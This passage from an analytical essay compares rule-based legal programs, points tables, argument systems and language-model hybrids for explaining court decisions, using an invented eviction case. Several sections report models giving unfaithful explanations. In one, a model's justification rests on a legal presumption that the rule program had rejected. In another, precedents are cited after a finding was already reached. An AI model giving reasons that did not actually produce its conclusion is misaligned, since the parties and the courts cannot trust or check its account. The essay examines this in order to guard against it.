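An explanation can accurately report a program's reasoning and still get the law wrong. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Sergot and colleagues explain that one natural way to code this clause reverses its effect. Prolog normally treats whatever it can't prove as false. If both parents are unknown, it can't prove that either qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and refuses citizenship. The printout would have accurately reported this reasoning, so a lawyer reading it could have found the mistake.

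### The eviction as a set of rules

Suppose the court codes the eviction statute like this, with an invented exception for written agreements:

1. Set the eviction aside if the notice was too short and the tenant had not agreed in writing to a shorter one.
2. A notice was too short if it gave the tenant fewer than 60 days to leave.
3. Set the eviction aside if the landlord had no licence to let the flat.
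4. Uphold the eviction if no rule sets it aside.

A clerk enters the date of the notice, the date by which the tenant had to leave, and the landlord's licence. The program prints this derivation:

- Set the eviction aside (rule 1), because
  - the notice was too short (rule 2), because
    - the landlord served it on 1 March,
    - it required the tenant to leave by 25 April, and
    - that is 55 days, which is fewer than 60; and
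  - the file contains no written agreement to a shorter notice.

If the clerk changes 25 April to 30 April, the notice gives exactly 60 days, so Rule 2 no longer applies and the program upholds the eviction. If she gives the tenant a large salary and removes the children, the outcome stays the same, because no rule mentions either. Anyone can confirm this by reading the four rules, whereas the audit of a language model needed 3,120 runs to detect a five-point effect in a single file.

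If the landlord also had no licence, rule 3 would still apply after he corrected the notice. If the court relied on a derivation that cited only the notice, it would give him the kind of useless advice that Arunkumar V found in language models. But the program can keep searching after it finds the first derivation and print every one, so the court can tell him everything he has to put right.

The last line of the derivation is less secure than the others. The program assumes that there was no agreement because it found none, but the landlord may have forgotten to send it. Sergot and colleagues consider this kind of assumption safe only where the legislation lists every relevant case. Rule 4 also depends on such an assumption, since the statute specifies when a court must set an eviction aside but does not require it to uphold all the others. A later paper from the same group, *The Treatment*,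 acknowledges that the method adds an "only if" to every rule, whether or not anyone intended one. A tenant who loses therefore learns only that the program found no rule in her favour, though a landlord who loses is given a ground.

### Points tables and competing arguments

Programs that predict outcomes can also use their stated reasons as the decision procedure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models people can understand directly, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A short points table is one such model. An invented table for bail might give two points for a missed court date, one for a pending charge and one for being under 23, and recommend detention at three points. A 22-year-old who has missed a court date scores three. If either factor were absent, the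 table would not recommend detaining him.

The defendant can see from the table exactly what counted against him, but it gives him little legal justification. It adds a point for youth because young defendants missed court more often in some dataset, and he may well ask why that should keep him in jail. The derivation in the eviction case shows what decided the outcome, and it also gives a legal justification because rule 2 restates the statute.

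*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models still need explaining. A printout of a model's steps, for instance, can include some that made no difference. A flowchart might start with whether the tenant has children, but lead to the same question about the notice either way. Every ruling would then mention whether the tenant had children, though this never affected the result.

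Formal argument systems are closer to a hearing. Someone enters both sides' arguments and records which ones attack which. The program accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected. Suppose the tenant argues that her notice was five days short. The landlord replies that she had learned of the eviction by text message a week earlier, and she answers that only formal notice counts. Nothing attacks her answer, so the program accepts it, rejects the landlord's reply, and accepts her first argument. It outputs the winning argument with the objections that were rejected, so the landlord can see where his case failed. But if he argues that a text message is formal enough, his argument and her answer attack each other, and the program can accept neither until somebody decides which is stronger.

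A system that explains its decisions with arguments belongs in this category only if those arguments also produce the decisions. Split-Up, a 1995 program for Australian family law, combined rules with neural networks that had learned from past judgments. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) reports that the networks could not explain their inferences, so separate argument structures supplied the explanations.

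### Language models that feed a rule program

Rule programs need someone to read the case papers and enter the facts. In recent hybrid systems, a language model does this and a rule program then decides.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, compared hybrids with unaided models on questions about American tax law. In the hybrids, the model translated each case into Prolog, and the program applied rules that people had written. The questions were either how much tax a person owed or whether a statement about a case was correct. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the 12 models.

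| Model | Tax owed, model alone | Tax owed, hybrid | True or false, model alone | True or false, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

In the hybrid, all 12 models calculated tax better but did worse on the true-or-false questions. A model that can already answer a simple question gains little from the rules, and it can still make mistakes when translating the case.

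Kordjamshidi and colleagues then altered the amounts and dates in the statutes and the cases. On true-or-false questions that involved numbers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it worked alone, but stayed at 95% in the hybrid. The researchers suspect that the models had partly memorized the original test, which is public. Courts need the hybrid's stability because a legislature may change sixty days to ninety. But the comparison somewhat favours the hybrid, because the correct answers to the altered questions came from running the same human-written rules. With GPT-4o, the hybrid's accuracy also fell, from 92% to 80%.

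Hybrids can also decline to answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Jurayj and others in which GPT-5 alone calculated 76% of tax bills correctly and 24% incorrectly. In a hybrid that could decline, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and the hybrid declined the other 48%. A court might prefer the hybrid if it had judges to decide the declined cases.

The rule program still improves accuracy when a model could read the rules itself. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested models on the intricate rules for legal citations. GPT-5.6 Sol got 42% of the tasks right unaided and 63% with the rules in its prompt. Across six models, accuracy rose from 43% unaided to 75% with a program that applied the rules.

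### Where the gap returns

A derivation guarantees only that the conclusion came from the rules and the facts as entered. If the landlord says he delivered the notice in March and the tenant says April, someone has to choose a date before the program can count the days. If a model chooses the landlord's date because of the tenant's surname, the derivation will show the correct day count but not the reason that date was chosen.

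Vague legal terms cause the same difficulty. Suppose the statute required "reasonable notice" instead of sixty days. Under Rule 2, a notice would be too short if it was unreasonable, and a model would have to decide whether this one was. The derivation would then read "set aside because the notice was unreasonable", whether the fifty-five days or the children had decided the model's answer. Sergot and colleagues left such terms for a person to judge. Their program could answer that Peter was a citizen "if he is of good character". COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a critical review of the project, warns that this person's view of good character may not match the courts'.

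Boven and colleagues built a hybrid system that applies a Dutch law letting an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed a bankrupt company's creditors, such as a director's sale of the company car to himself. A language model interprets the law's vague terms, deciding whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether those involved knew or should have known that it would. A rule program combines these findings with the dates. With each of three models, the hybrid got six or seven of ten verdicts right. The cases were mostly hard ones from a journal of noteworthy judgments, and the models had the most trouble deciding what those involved knew or should have known.

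In one case, the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The law presumes knowledge for some transactions in the last year before a bankruptcy. The explanation by one model, from the French company Mistral, relied on that presumption even though the transaction came four years before the bankruptcy. The rule program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the explanation was not changed. A court that published that explanation would have given the parties a ground that the decision procedure had rejected.

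Boven and colleagues also gave the models earlier judgments to consult. This changed their explanations but hardly changed how often their findings were correct. GPT-5.5 cited a 2006 judgment to support its finding that a payment was voluntary, although it had reached the same finding without any precedents. In another case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same judgment to support opposite conclusions about harm to creditors.

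Someone also has to interpret the law to write the rules, deciding, for example, whether the eviction statute covers this kind of tenancy and whether a notice that is nearly long enough is valid. Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues observe in *The Devil in the Detail* that coding the law requires an agreed interpretation, which often doesn't exist. In Sadowski and Chudziak's *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), language models write the formal version of a tax statute, and their choice of interpretation could be as hard to explain as any other output. But if the court fixes and publishes an interpretation before the tenant appears, that interpretation can't depend on her surname.

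So the techniques that Liu and Li's judges used to justify biased results would still work in a hybrid, because they all operate on the rules or the facts that go into the program. They would be easier to catch, though, since the hybrid records each finding separately and an auditor can test each one. A court could also put each question to the model in a separate run and remove any information the question doesn't require. For example, it could remove the tenant's name when the model only has to read a date off a notice, but it may well have to keep the information about the children when the question is what notice is reasonable for a family.

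### Deciding first and searching for a derivation

The legal theorists who consider minds more opaque than algorithms proposed a different combination. An "intuitive" module learns from past cases which decisions go with which problems, and suggests a ruling. A "rational" module then uses formal logic to search backwards from the ruling for a legal justification. If it can't find one, it can veto the ruling and have the first module suggest another, or the two modules can revise the ruling together.

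The veto guarantees that every published ruling follows from the coded law and the facts as entered. If the landlord had given two days' notice and the intuitive module proposed upholding the eviction, the search would fail. This is a stricter check than having a language model justify its own ruling, because the logic module can't make up for a missing rule with fluent prose.

However, the logic module's veto, like a judge's veto over her own hunches, can't settle a case in which either ruling would pass. Suppose the court adds a rule that excuses a short notice if it caused the tenant no real hardship, and the evidence of hardship could support either finding. The logic module can then justify either ruling, so it approves whichever one it receives from the intuitive module. If the intuitive module's output depends on surnames, the surname decides the case but doesn't appear in the derivation.

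When the coded law and the facts allow only one outcome, the logic module could have found it alone, and the intuitive module adds at most some speed. The intuitive module affects the result only when more than one outcome passes, and the veto doesn't affect which of them it chooses. The system would be better if the logic module also searched for a justification of the opposite ruling. If both searches succeeded, the court would know that the derivation had not settled the case, and could give it to a judge.

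### What the printed reasons cost

One objection to all these designs is that they give up accuracy. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), simple models tend to be less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the trade-off "heavily debated" and cites Rudin's view that interpretable systems often do just as well.

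When researchers have measured how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, the loss has often been small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes a comparison of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives scores of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an interpretable one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its conclusion differs from Rudin's: predictors built from explanations of the opaque model scored up to 0.895, so someone could keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much about the task, though not about any one decision.

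Rules may also perform worse than opaque models mainly in hard cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested rules for allocating donated kidneys on 21,574 past cases. The rules did about as well as an opaque model in the more certain cases, and their overall shortfall came mostly from the less certain ones. A court could use rules to decide the plain cases and send the rest to judges.

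These studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which for evictions are judges' decisions. An opaque model that had learned that judges favour sympathetic tenants would predict their rulings better than the four rules, but the rules would still apply the sixty-day limit better.

A more serious objection is that nobody can write down all the law's exceptions. Sergot and colleagues encoded the exceptions stated in the Act, sometimes with difficulty. Where the Home Secretary could extend a time limit if he thought fit, they added a rule that applied only if he had done so. Where the Act covered people who would have become citizens if they had not died, they had to write another set of rules, which they call "extremely tedious". They also chose a statute so new that no court had yet interpreted it.

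Judges keep adding exceptions that no statute lists. Suppose the tenant hid from the landlord for five days to avoid being served the notice on time. The program would count fifty-five days and set the eviction aside, whereas a judge might say that the tenant can't benefit from hiding. The court could add that exception afterwards and apply it to everyone, but someone has to recognize the need for it first. A workable system would therefore have to let either party argue before a judge that the rules lack a needed exception.

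### A choice of design

To apply a sixty-day rule to undisputed dates, a court could use a system with four rules and print the derivation instead of having a language model write the judgment. Premise 3 is therefore wrong to treat the model's unfaithful reasons as unavoidable in such a case, like a judge's. The court can't excuse the model by pointing out that judges rationalize, because nobody can rebuild a judge to decide only by the reasons she prints, while a system that does so only requires someone to write the rules and keep them up to date.

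The parity argument holds up better in disputes about whom to believe or what is reasonable. No existing system can derive answers to those questions without leaving the difficult step to a person or a model, and many contested cases depend on such a step. Even then, the court can print the steps the program derived, mark the findings it did not derive, and say who or what made each one. The landlord would then know that a model chose the start date and the program counted the days from it.
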